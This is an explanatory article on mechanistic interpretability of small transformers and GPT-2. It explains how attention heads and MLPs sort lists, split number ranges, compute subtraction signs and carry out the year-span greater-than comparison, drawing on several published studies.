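The input with the highest loss was a permutation of 0, 6, 7, ..., 14. After writing 0, the model has to write 6, but the head's attention score is higher for 0. The model still sorts this list correctly, along with the other eight. Qi and Zhong think this is most likely because all nine sets appeared in training. That would explain why the model learned to sort them correctly, but not how it does so when the head attends more to the wrong number. The direct path, which bypasses the head, could compensate by lowering the output score of the number just written at every step, since that number is never the next answer in this task. Ablating the direct path and testing the nine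 sets would show whether it does.

Models trained on different data can fail on different lists. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer, mostly on lists of 16 different numbers. In one group of models, removing the second attention layer left accuracy at 100%, so a single head was enough. That head attended most to the next larger number and partly to numbers beyond it. These models sorted random lists perfectly but failed on shuffled runs of consecutive integers, such as 31 to 46, where every gap is 1. Their training lists were sparse, and random lists of 16 almost never look like such runs. Qi and Zhong's model, which was trained on crowded lists, was instead weakest at the largest gap.

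The failure matters more on longer lists, because the gaps between numbers shrink when more of them come from the same range. This group's accuracy fell as the lists grew, while models that used both attention layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly. At average gaps, the second head in those models attended to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first head.

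An intervention by Gatmiry and colleagues suggests why. With 250 as the last number written, they forced the first head to attend to a larger number of their choice. The key the second head attended to most usually fell between 250 and the chosen number. This key rose with the chosen number, levelling off at about 300. The first head therefore seems to set an upper limit, so the second has to search only a narrow range above the last output. The second head's scores depend almost entirely on the first MLP's output, so attention alone doesn't make this comparison.

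### When numbers repeat

A strict "greater than" fails when a number occurs twice. To sort 4, 4, 9, the model must write 4 twice, but if the head passes only numbers above 4, the model writes 9 after the first 4. If the head also passed numbers equal to the query, the model would keep writing 4. The query token is 4 at both steps, so the model also needs its position in the output to tell them apart.

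Qi and Zhong describe a rule that would work. It counts the numbers in the list that exceed the last number written, and the places still to fill. If the first count is at least as large as the second, the rule writes the next larger number, and otherwise it repeats the last one. After the first 4, one number exceeds 4 and two places are left, so the rule repeats 4. After the second 4, one number exceeds 4 and one place is left, so it writes 9.

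They then trained the same kind of model on lists of ten numbers from 0 to 9, with repeats allowed. When trained on ordinary random lists, the model did badly on lists with only a few different values. Given five 0s and five 1s, for example, it often confused the two near the middle of the output. So for the final version, they generated harder lists by choosing a set of allowed digits and then drawing every number from that set.

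After about 9,000 batches, this model sorted 98.6% of random lists and 96.8% of hard ones, in samples of 4,000 each. The example errors occur where the output should change from one number to another. Given five 1s and five 9s, the model wrote the 1s correctly, then an 8, then four 9s. Given six 8s and four 9s, it wrote one 8 too many. Clipping each prediction's loss at 0.02 during training raised the two accuracies to 99.5% and 97.1%.

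### Sorting by counting

Another model did better on a task that looks harder, because the list varies in length and the model can't see its own earlier answers. The models above are causal, which means that each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This model's attention is bidirectional, so every position can attend to the whole list. It receives between one and ten numbers, again with repeats, and gives all its answers at once, with the smallest number at the first position, the next at the second, and so on. It made no errors in initial testing and got only two wrong out of a million further hard lists.

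The next-larger rule is no use here. The query token is whatever number happens to stand at that place in the unsorted list, and it gives no information about which number belongs there after sorting. Qi and Zhong found that the model instead scores every possible answer x with a formula. For a list a₀, a₁, ..., let

f(x) = Σ min(0, aᵢ − x)

where the sum runs over the numbers in the list. Counting places from 0, the number at place k of the sorted list is the x that maximises f(x) + (k + 0.5)x.

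To see why, increase x by 1. The second term gains k + 0.5, and f loses 1 for every number in the list that is no larger than the old x. The total therefore keeps rising while at most k numbers are that small, and it falls once there are k + 1. It peaks exactly where x reaches the number for place k, and the extra half prevents ties. For the list 3, 10:

| x | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
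| f(x) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −6 | −7 | −9 |
| f(x) + 0.5x, for place 0 | 1 | **1.5** | 1 | −1.5 | −2 | −3.5 |
| f(x) + 1.5x, for place 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 7.5 | **8** | 7.5 |

The peaks are at 3 and 10. The formula also handles repeated numbers. For the list 3, 3, 10, the score for place 1 is 4.5 at x = 3 and 4 at x = 4, so the formula gives 3 again.

Each part of the formula corresponds to something in the weights. In the OV circuit, each digit's effect on the output scores is roughly two straight lines that meet in a peak at that digit, which is the shape of min(0, aᵢ − x) with a slope added. At most positions, the head attends almost equally to the digits 0 to 8, which adds up their contributions. The digit 9 gets less attention, but this doesn't affect the sum because min(0, 9 − x) is 0 for every possible answer. Attending to the start token raises the scores of larger answers. The ratio of the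 start token's attention to a digit's attention grows almost linearly with k, as the term (k + 0.5)x requires. Softmax divides all the attention weights by the same total, which doesn't change which answer has the highest score, so the method works for lists of any length.

Place 0 is an exception. There the head attends more to small numbers, so it appears to find the minimum with a ranking rule.

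This model is a partial exception to the argument that an attention-only model must compare numbers in its QK circuit, because most of the comparison happens when it chooses the highest output score. The one-layer sorting models of Weiss and colleagues seemed to count in a similar way.

### Holding the query fixed

The causal model did worse even though it could attend to its own output and always had ten numbers to sort. The bidirectional model can only sort by counting, but Qi and Zhong think the causal model mixed counting with the next-larger rule, though they are not certain. For query and key tokens from 0 to 4, its attention is fairly even, which suits counting. For those from 5 to 9, the QK table is partly upper-triangular. The triangle appears early in training, after which attention begins to even out but succeeds only in the first few rows. In their view, the causal model begins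 with the wrong method because the next-larger rule is easier to start learning, but harder to get right when numbers repeat.

To test this, they gave the causal model the same query vector for every token, so that its attention scores could no longer depend on the last number written. The loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003 and accuracy rose to 100%. In the OV circuit, each digit again had a peaked effect, as in the bidirectional model.

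The result shows that a causal head can sort lists with repeats without comparing the query with the keys, and it supports the idea that access to the last output through the query had made the task harder to learn. It isn't evidence against the comparison in the model without repeats, whose QK table clearly changes with the query. It also doesn't show that the comparison was unused in the original model with repeats. The query seems to have been fixed during training, so the experiment probably compares two separately trained models rather than replacing the query in one trained model.

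The intervention also leaves the numbers the model has generated available as key tokens, and the last one still reaches the output along the direct path. It therefore removes less than Qi and Zhong suggest when they describe the model as ignoring those numbers. Their code uses the same query vector at every position, so the query can't carry the place k either. The model must get k another way, perhaps from the position vectors on the direct path.

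The 100% figure may also hide rare errors, as it did at first for the bidirectional model. Only 92,378 lists of ten digits are possible if repeats are allowed and order is ignored, so checking them all, as was done for the 3,003 sets, would have been practical.

In the original model with repeats, swapping query vectors would test the mixture directly. If the model relies on counting for small numbers, replacing the query vector for 1 with the one for 3 should barely change its attention to the digits up to 4. If it relies on a cut-off for large numbers, replacing the query vector for 6 with the one for 8 should move attention from 7 to 9.

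## Sorting with two heads: dividing the number range

One head is enough to sort a list of different numbers. When a model has two, each may handle only some of the numbers. Callum McDougall published a model of this kind as a puzzle for other interpretability researchers in *Mech Interp Challenge October* (2023). The model has one attention layer with two heads and no MLP. Each input is a list, a separator and the sorted list, such as 11, 2, 5, 0, 3, 9, separator, 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 11. The model learns to predict each sorted number from the tokens before it.

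McDougall gave his own solution a month later, in *Mech Interp Challenge November*. In the sorted half, the heads attend to the next larger number and copy it, while the separator attends to the smallest number in the list. One head handles values from about 28 to 37, and the other handles most of the rest.

If x, y and z are close together in increasing order, x often attends more to z than to y, yet the model still correctly outputs y. McDougall traced this to the OV circuit, which helps the model choose among the nearby numbers that attention picks out. Attending to a number also raises the output scores of slightly smaller numbers and lowers those of slightly larger ones. Suppose that attending to y adds 10 to y's score and −2 to z's, and that attending to z adds 10 to z's score and 4 to y's. With 40% of the attention on y and 60% on z, y scores 6.4 and z scores 5.2, so the model outputs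 y.

### How the band finds the next number

Urdshals and Urdshals used McDougall's design to study how the division between heads develops. Like their one-head version, the baseline model sorts ten different numbers from 0 to 50. Its residual stream has 96 dimensions. They trained it with weight decay and layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position, and computed the loss only on its predictions of the sorted numbers.

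There are about 12.8 billion ways to choose ten numbers from 51, and the training data held 150,000 lists, so training covered at most one set in 85,000. The model's loss was the same on new lists as on the training lists, so memorisation cannot explain its performance. Qi and Zhong's model, by contrast, could have been trained on every possible set many times.

As in the one-head version, the QK table has a band of high scores just above the diagonal. Suppose the last number written is 10, and 12 and 15 come next in sorted order. The scores fall from left to right along the band, so 12 scores higher than 15, while 10 itself scores near zero.

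How much more attention weight 12 gets than 15 depends on the slope. If the score falls by g points each time the number increases by 1, 12 scores 3g points higher than 15 and gets e^(3g) times as much weight. With g = 1, this ratio is about 20, but it is only 2.7 for two numbers that differ by 1. Lists with small gaps therefore need a steeper slope.

### Which head copies which numbers

By the end of training, the OV circuits of the two heads have bright diagonals in different places. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting. In their baseline model, one head copies three separate ranges of numbers and the other copies the two ranges in between. Across three random seeds, the number of ranges varied by at most one.

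The division depends on the number a head attends to, not on the query token. In McDougall's model, if the last number written is 25 and the next is 30, the head for 28 to 37 should supply the answer. If the last number is 35 and the next is 41, the other head should supply it, even though 35 is between 28 and 37.

A head must still attend to something when the answer is in the other head's ranges, because its attention weights sum to 1. If it attends to the answer, its OV circuit adds little to that number's score. If it attends to a larger number in one of its own ranges, it raises the score of a wrong answer, and the other head has to outweigh it. The division also breaks the QK tables into blocks that reflect the ranges. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, the earlier post on the project, describes triangular blocks that become sharp only late in training.

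Urdshals and Urdshals therefore read the two tables together. They count a cell in a head's QK table as active only if the key is larger than the query and that head is the one that copies the key. Any other bright cell may show where the head attends, but it doesn't show that the head supplies the answer.

The active cells of the baseline model form nine blocks. The five blocks that touch the diagonal account for about 99% of the predictions and have average losses between 0.02 and 0.04. The other four cover large gaps, where the next number lies beyond a whole range belonging to the other head. One of these four never occurs in the training data, and the other three have average losses of 0.30, 0.58 and 0.62. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 55% on the correct number, compared with 97% for a loss of 0.03.

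These rare cases make up 0.9% of the predictions but about 13% of the total loss. In two of the four blocks the scores even rise with the key, so the highest scores are at the wrong end of the range. McDougall likewise found that his model could fail on lists with large jumps. His explanation, as for the single-head model's weakness, was that such lists are rare in training.

### Three stages of training

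Urdshals and Urdshals tracked the loss and two measures of complexity to follow how the division develops. One measure, the circuit rank, is the sum of the ranks of all the QK and OV tables. Two heads have four tables, each of rank 48 before training, so the circuit rank starts at 192.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much the weights can change without harming the model. Take all the weight settings near a minimum of the loss whose loss is less than ε above it, and let V(ε) be their volume. As ε approaches zero,

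V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the LLC.

Consider a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂. If its loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε, so the LLC is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can take any value, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so the LLC is ½. A lower LLC means a broader minimum and, by this standard, a simpler model.

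For a real network, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weight settings near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The definition applies only at a minimum, which a model in the middle of training has not reached. Lau and colleagues argue that comparisons between training stages are still reliable, even though individual values are not.

The baseline model went through these stages:

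| Stage | Loss | LLC | Circuit rank | OV circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning (about 100 steps) | Falls steeply | Rises steeply | Constant | Diagonals begin to form |
| Overlapping heads | Nearly flat | Nearly flat | Constant | Both heads copy some of the same numbers |
| Splitting (from about step 1,000) | Falls further | Falls, then settles | Falls | Heads copy separate ranges |

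The model can already sort in the second stage, so it does not need to divide the number range between its heads to get the right answers. While the heads were dividing the range, the loss decreased on lists like those in training but not on lists with smaller gaps between numbers.

Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that splitting the number range between two heads is simpler than having both cover the same numbers. The timing supports this, but the LLC also fell slightly in their one-head model, which had no second head to share the range with. *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* is more cautious than the later paper and calls the link between the fall in the LLC and specialisation intuitive but not conclusively shown. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) also found that changes in this kind of measure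 coincided with changes in a transformer's internal structure, and they too call the evidence suggestive.

The circuit rank is a less reliable guide. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed layer normalisation, the rank dropped sharply early in training. The tables had become simpler, but the model could still sort only about 20% of the time. The LLC began to fall much later, when the heads divided the numbers and the loss improved.

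### How gaps in the training lists change the division

Ten random numbers from 0 to 50 have an average gap of 52/11 ≈ 4.7 between neighbours in sorted order. When a two-head model is trained on such lists, the heads divide the number range between them. Urdshals and Urdshals also built a training set with an average gap of 2.2 by repeatedly discarding lists with large gaps, and training on it led to a different arrangement of the heads.

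At first, the heads again divided the numbers, this time into more and smaller ranges. Then one head's ranges shrank until its OV diagonal was negative across all the numbers, while the other head began copying every number. The two heads had similar QK tables, so they attended to mostly the same numbers, but the copying head raised those numbers' output scores and the other head lowered them. Urdshals and Urdshals call this copy-suppression.

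The name comes from a head in GPT-2 small. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found that if earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the token's score, which makes the model less overconfident. They could explain 76.9% of the head's impact this way. In the sorting model, both heads are in the same layer, so neither can respond to the other's output the way the GPT-2 head responds to earlier layers.

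The suppressing head in the sorting model makes the output more confident. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the head's output with its average, accuracy did not change, but the loss rose slightly and the probabilities became more spread out. This is unexpected for a head that lowers the scores of the numbers it attends to. One possible explanation is that it lowers the runners-up more than the correct answer, for instance by attending to them more, but the ablation does not test this.

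The average gap does not determine the outcome alone. The variance of the gaps matters as well, as these two-head models show:

| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers, large gaps discarded | 2.0 | 1.6 | One head sorts |
| Ten numbers, large gaps discarded | 2.2 | 2.2 | Copy-suppression |
| Ten numbers, large gaps discarded | 2.7 | 3.9 | Splitting |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to 8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | One head sorts |
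| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | Copy-suppression |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | Splitting |
| Ten random numbers | 4.7 | 14.7 | Splitting |
| Twenty-three random numbers | 2.2 | 2.3 | One head sorts |

When only one head sorts, the other head's tables are orders of magnitude smaller. At a similar mean gap, as variance increases, the model goes from using one sorting head to copy-suppression, and then to splitting the number range between the heads. The mean and variance together do not fully determine which solution the model learns. With a mean gap of 2.2, lists of ten led to copy-suppression, while lists of twenty-three, with almost the same variance, led to a single sorting head.

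Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that uniform gaps make the task easy enough for one head to do alone, so weight decay shrinks the other. A head with small weights cannot dominate the other head in any range, but it can still make small corrections everywhere. The change seems hard to reverse. Further training on lists with small gaps turned a splitting model into a copy-suppressing one, but training a copy-suppressing model further on ordinary lists did not turn it back.

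When the heads do split the numbers, the gaps also influence the size of the ranges. Suppose the scores in a row can fall by 20 points in total. Over 50 numbers, the slope is 0.4, and the next number gets only 1.5 times the weight of the one directly after it. Over ten numbers, the slope is 2 and the ratio is 7.4. Lists with small gaps require steep slopes, which short ranges allow.

The measurements fit this account. Urdshals and Urdshals multiplied each model's average slope, relative to the size of its QK scores, by the mean gap in its training lists. The line they fitted to these products rises only from about 0.48 at a mean gap of 2.5 to 0.54 at 18.3. The ranges also grew with the mean gap. The evidence is a correlation across models, since they did not alter a trained model's slopes to test whether this changed its performance on different gaps.

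### Without weight decay and with more heads

In a model trained without weight decay, which favours small weights, the heads still divided the numbers and the LLC still fell between steps 1,985 and 10,066. The division was weaker, noisier and clear mainly for numbers below 20, and the circuit rank did not fall. Urdshals and Urdshals take this as evidence that networks tend towards simpler solutions without explicit pressure, though they note in their earlier post that the Adam optimiser they used for training still leaves some such pressure. The model without weight decay also had the lowest loss of any they trained, which suggests that good sorting does not require a clean division.

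Adding heads did not always divide the numbers into more parts. With three heads, two split the numbers between them, while the third first copied a small range and then switched to copy-suppression at around step 5,900. With four heads, three initially split the numbers and the fourth performed copy-suppression. By about step 150,000, one of the copying heads had expanded to cover every number and seemed to do most of the sorting, while two others made small adjustments.

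### Testing one head at a time

If two heads divide the numbers, the effect of removing one depends on which numbers the test uses. Suppose that removing the head for 28 to 37 in McDougall's model makes every answer in that range wrong and affects no others. A test on lists without numbers in that range would find no effect. With lists of ten random numbers from 0 to 50, about 20% of the answers would be wrong, but only 9% of the lists would be fully sorted, because about 91% contain at least one number in the range.

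Results should therefore be reported separately for each range, grouped by the correct next number and not by the query token. Urdshals and Urdshals report head ablations only for the copy-suppression model, and only as averages over all numbers. In that model, accuracy alone would suggest that the suppressing head does nothing, so a test also needs the loss or the logit difference. (A small effect could also mean that the other head compensates.)

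Swapping query vectors has the same problem. Suppose McDougall's model is sorting 20, 24, 30, 34, 42 and has just written 24. The next number is 30, which the head for 28 to 37 copies. Replacing that head's query vector with one computed from 30 should change the output to 34, because 30 and 34 are both in the head's range. The same swap in the other head should have little effect.

If the new query vector comes from 34, the next-larger rule predicts 42, which is in the second head's range. Swapping the query vector only in the first head should remove that head's support for 30, but it leaves the second head's query vector unchanged, so that head's attention to 42 should not increase. The swap could then fail even though the two heads together follow the rule exactly. Swapping the query vectors in both heads avoids this problem, and comparing the result with the single-head swaps shows which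 head supplies each answer.

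## Comparisons made after attention: subtraction signs and GPT-2's year spans

In the list-maximum and sorting models, the correct answer is always a number in the list, so a head can pick it out by its score and copy it. A head can't do this when the answer is a plus or minus sign, or a year that appears nowhere in the text. It can still fetch the numbers the answer depends on, but a later part of the model may have to compare them.

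### The sign of a − b

A one-layer transformer with four heads and an MLP of 512 neurons has learned to subtract numbers below 100. Given "46 − 16 =", it outputs the sign "+" and then the difference "30". It predicts the sign at the "=" token with about 98.5% accuracy. A difference of zero counts as positive.

Attention could make this comparison. A head that followed a ranking rule would attend to the larger of the two numbers, and its output could carry that number's position. The answer is positive if the larger number comes before the minus sign and negative if it comes after.

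The trained model works more simply, with one head always attending to a and another always attending to b. A third puts about 0.6 of its weight on b and 0.1 on a, the fourth does the reverse, and both divide the rest between the "−" and "=" tokens. The heads therefore select numbers mainly by position, not size. The query token is always "=", so swapping query vectors between two subtraction problems would change nothing.

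Each head adds an amount to every neuron's input, and this amount depends on the number the head attends to. For one typical neuron, the amounts lie roughly on straight lines, and the heads that read a have the opposite slope to those that read b. A straight line accounts for 89% and 97% of the variation in the two heads that always read one number, and for 53% and 68% in the other two. Added together, the contributions give approximately

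neuron input = c₁(a − b) + c₂

with c₁ = −0.024 and c₂ = 0.126 for this neuron. For 46 − 16, the input is −0.594, which the neuron replaces with zero. For 16 − 46, the input is 0.846, which passes through. The neuron's own cut-off is slightly off, because its input reaches zero at a − b = 5.25, so it is also weakly active for 20 − 17.

Most neurons of this kind, when active, raise the output score of the minus sign and lower that of the plus sign. Otherwise, the model defaults to "plus". Removing the embeddings of both numbers left an output score of 18.6 for plus and 6.2 for minus. Accuracy fell to 50.5%, which is the share of the 10,000 possible sums in which a is at least as large as b.

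Three changes to the neurons test this account:

| Change | Loss on the sign | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 98.5% |
| Set the 270 neurons that depend on a − b to zero | 3.79 | 12.7% |
| Set the other 242 neurons to zero | 0.069 | 98.5% |
| Replace every neuron's input with its linear fit | 0.080 | 97.9% |

Setting the 270 neurons to zero seems to damage more than the comparison. A model that always answered "minus" would be right 49.5% of the time, so the ablated model's 12.7% accuracy suggests that it often outputs something other than a sign. The linear fits are better evidence because they discard everything about the two numbers except their difference, and the model still loses less than one percentage point of accuracy.

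The fits do not prove that the task requires an MLP. If the score for plus rose linearly with a − b and the score for minus fell linearly, the two lines could cross at zero, and the higher score would give the sign. But in this model, the heads have a negligible direct effect on the output scores. The MLP produces nearly all of the difference between the plus and minus scores, and its neurons turn a straight line into a bent one, flat on one side and sloped on the other.

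### Year spans in GPT-2

Unlike the subtraction model, which trained only on arithmetic problems, GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text. It is a language model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how it completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number from 33 to 99.

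They left out all years that GPT-2 encodes as a single token. GPT-2 splits 1732 into 17 and 32, but 1700 is a single token, so 00 never follows 17 in ordinary text. The prompts used 120 nouns, centuries from 11 to 17 and start years ending in 02 to 98.

Their main measure is the probability difference. If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year and p(y) for the probability of the two-digit answer y, it is

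Σ p(y) over y > YY, minus Σ p(y) over y ≤ YY

If the model puts 90% of its probability on valid years and 8% on invalid ones, the difference is 82%. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts, and its most probable answer was always valid.

A model that always answered 99 would have a probability difference of 100% without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured the sharpness of the cut-off, p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1), which averaged 6.0%. GPT-2's probabilities rise abruptly just after the start year and drop 15 to 20 years later. The drop probably reflects how long wars, reigns and similar events last in the training text.

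### Replacing the start year with 01

To find the parts of GPT-2 that produce this cut-off, Hanna and colleagues replaced a component's input with vectors from a source run in which the start year ends in 01. Suppose the base prompt has 1732 and the source prompt has 1701. If the component normally raises the scores for years after 32, it should now raise the scores for years after 01, including the 31 wrong answers from 02 to 32. The more the probability difference falls, the more the component matters.

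They used path patching, which confines the swap to a chosen route, and worked backwards from the output. Layers are numbered from 0, and head 9.1 is head 1 in layer 9.

| Route tested | Components with the largest effect |
|---|---|
| Directly to the output | MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 |
| Through MLP 11 | MLPs 8 to 10 |
| Through MLP 10 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| Through MLP 9 | MLP 8 and head 9.1 |
| Through MLP 8 | Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 |

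The MLPs at the last token cannot read the start year directly from its earlier position, so an attention head has to move that information to the last token. The seven heads in the table attend from the last token to the two digits of the start year. A poster by Hanna and colleagues also includes head 6.1.

To test these components together, Hanna and colleagues gave the real start year only to the circuit they had found and the 1701 prompt to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the full model's (the rounded figures give 89.0%). When they swapped the two inputs, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on invalid years than on valid ones.

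Part of the missing performance comes from MLPs outside the circuit. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) kept all of GPT-2's MLPs but only the eight heads on the longer list, which gave a probability difference of 76.8%. The heads its automated method selected reached 76.1%. The task therefore needs only a small share of the model's 144 heads, though not necessarily one particular set.

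### What the heads and MLPs do

The heads and the MLPs affect the answer in different ways. Hanna and colleagues multiplied each component's output by the matrix GPT-2 uses to produce output scores, a method called the logit lens. This shows which tokens' scores the component raises.

When the start year is 1732, the output of a typical circuit head favours 32 over every other token. But 32 is not a valid answer, since the end year has to be greater. The head is only copying the start year, just as the OV circuit of a sorting head copies a number from the list.

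MLPs 9 and 10 favour end years later than the start year. Their heatmaps, with start years down the side and possible end years along the bottom, show the triangular pattern of a "greater than" rule. MLP 11 favours roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which limits the length of the event. MLP 8's heatmap shows only a diagonal, like those of the attention heads.

MLP 8 affects the output mostly through later MLPs. Swapping its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14%, and swapping its routes through other MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 9 the two figures were 28% and 32%, and for MLP 10 they were 56% and 16%. The comparison therefore builds up over several layers.

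Hanna and colleagues also swapped the heads' inputs separately. The circuit stopped working when they supplied the 1701 prompt to the value vectors, but supplying it to the queries and keys reduced performance by only 15%. The content that the heads fetch therefore matters most, as one would expect if the heads copy the start year and the MLPs do the comparison.

The 15% is not zero, however, which points to a weakness of the swap. The heads attend to some start years more strongly than others, with no simple relation to the size of the year, and their attention to 01 is rather low. A swap from 1701 can therefore change both which year a head copies and how much of it. A source prompt with 1760 would be a more specific test. If the heads carry the start year, copying their output from that run into the run with 1732 should move the cut-off from 32 to 60, and the reverse swap should move it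 from 60 to 32.

### Why the attention scores cannot make this comparison

The prompt contains 32 but not 33, 41 or any other candidate for the end year. These candidates are possible outputs, with no positions in the context and therefore no key vectors. A head at the last token can only weight the tokens in the context, so it cannot score or attend to a candidate end year, even if its scores follow a perfect next-larger rule.

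In the subtraction model, by contrast, both numbers are in the context, so the attention scores could have singled out the larger one, but training happened to produce another solution. With the year spans, the attention scores could not have compared the start year with the candidate end years, however the model was trained.

The argument rules out the QK circuit but not the whole attention layer. If the OV circuit's row for 32 were high from 33 to 99 and low from 00 to 32, a head could attend to 32 and raise all the valid answers at once. Mușat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, remarks that a single-layer transformer could in principle solve the task, and an OV table like this is one way to do it.

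In GPT-2, such a table could only be approximate, because an exact step for the 97 start years has rank 97 and the heads' value vectors have only 64 entries. An approximation might be good enough, so we can't tell from the rank alone where GPT-2 makes the comparison. The logit lens gives better evidence, because the heads' outputs peak at the start year and the triangle first appears in the MLPs.

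### How neurons combine into a cut-off

No single neuron in an MLP can produce a cut-off that moves with the start year. Each neuron has a fixed list of effects on the output scores, and its activation only multiplies that list by a number. Its contribution to the score of end year y is

activation(YY) × effect(y)

This is a rank-1 table, like one component of a QK circuit. A sum of ten neurons has rank at most 10, but an exact step for all 97 start years needs at least 97 neurons.

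A few neurons can approximate the step. In an invented example, one neuron lowers the scores of years up to 30 when the start year is 30 or later, and another lowers the scores of years up to 60 when the start year is 60 or later. For a start year of 45, only the first neuron is active, so the years from 31 to 45 keep their scores although they are wrong. Extra neurons with cut-offs at 40 and 50 would reduce the error.

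Hanna and colleagues swapped each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 separately and found that most had almost no effect. The combined output of the ten most important neurons formed an imperfect triangle, and the combined outputs of the top 100 and top 200 formed sharper ones. These neurons are less regular than those in the example. The fourth most important raises later years whatever the start year, and the tenth lowers all years when the start year is near the end of the century.

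It is less clear how the MLPs read the start year. The years appear in order in plots of the MLPs' input and of head 7.10's outputs. The token embeddings already have most of this order, apart from a separate cluster for 02 to 09. But when Hanna and colleagues removed the plotted dimensions, performance barely changed. When they erased all the year information that a linear readout could extract from the heads' output, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

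The ordered arrangement may therefore matter less than it seems. GPT-2 could have learned a separate set of later years for each start year, in which case the MLPs would work as a lookup table. Hanna and colleagues could not determine whether GPT-2 does this or uses a more general knowledge of numbers, and suggest that the mechanism lies somewhere in between.

### Reanalyses with transcoders

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many take part in several unrelated computations. A transcoder is a wider network trained to imitate an MLP while using only a few of its own units, called features, at a time. Two later projects used transcoders to study the year-span task.

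One of them, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder and ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17".

The features that varied most between prompts responded to ranges of start years. They raised the years after their range and lowered the years before it, much like the neurons in the invented example. Their input came from two-digit numbers through head 9.1, which agrees with the swaps. With fewer than 24 features, the transcoder performed better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised all years about equally, made performance drop sharply, and even the whole transcoder did not match the original MLP. The method treats attention weights as given, so it cannot show how head 9.1 finds the start year.

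Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers as well as their own. Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose the features that most affected GPT-2's answers to a single prompt, with the start year 1711, and then tested them on other start years. The results were less orderly:

| Feature | Start years for which it is active | Effect on the answer |
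|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Raises years above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | Raises years from about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Raises years around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Raises small numbers and lowers large ones |
| 399423 | Odd years | Raises even years and lowers odd ones |

Feature 425104 raises 62 even when the start year is 90, so it cannot by itself make the cut-off move with the start year. Goodfire presents this as a difference from the neurons in the original study, although one of the most important neurons in MLP 10 also raises later years regardless of the start year. A sum of such contributions can still depend correctly on the start year if other features correct it.

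The features that respond to one start year or a few look more like entries in a lookup table. But the choice of prompt favours them, because a feature active only for 1711 can rank highly on that prompt and be useless on the other 99. Goodfire acknowledges that combining scores from several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. It also found that some features respond to a wider range of numbers in ordinary text than in the test prompts, but could not explain why.

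### Directions inside the heads

Transcoders decompose the MLPs. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) instead uses singular-value decomposition to split the QK circuits of heads 5.5, 6.9 and 9.1 into 64 singular directions each.

In head 9.1, one direction gave the last two digits of the start year the highest score on every prompt, and another did so on 99.8% of them. A third consistently favoured the first token of the text. In head 6.9, one direction picked out the start year on every prompt, contributing 10.7 points on average. These results explain in more detail how the heads find the right position.

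The evidence does not support Ahmad and colleagues' further claim that the directions encode numerical comparison. A direction that always favours the start year, whether it is 1714 or 1789, picks out a number regardless of its size, and the context contains no candidate end year to compare it with. A high score for the start year also does not show that a direction matters. One direction in head 9.1 gave the start year the highest score on 90.9% of prompts, but the procedure that selected useful directions reduced that direction's weight almost to zero.

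That procedure removed about 95% of the directions across the model's heads and MLPs while trying to preserve its output probabilities. The reduced model gave the same answer as GPT-2 on only about 33% of the year-span prompts, compared with 77% and 86% on two language tasks. The reduced model could give a different answer and still compare correctly, because 1741 and 1745 are both valid end years for a war that began in 1732. Ahmad and colleagues do not report how often the answers were valid, so the effect on the comparison is unknown.

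### From one template to other prompts

A circuit found with one sentence template may depend on that template, so Hanna and colleagues tried other prompts. Some require a larger number, and others require a smaller or an exact one.

| Prompt | GPT-2's answer | Year-span circuit in use? |
|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Later years | Yes, recovers 98.8% of performance |
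| The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17 | Larger numbers | Yes, recovers 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Larger numbers | Partly, recovers 67.8% |
| The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Later years, wrongly | Yes |
| The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Larger numbers, wrongly | Yes |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | YY itself, wrongly | No |
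| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | Numbers on both sides of YY | No |

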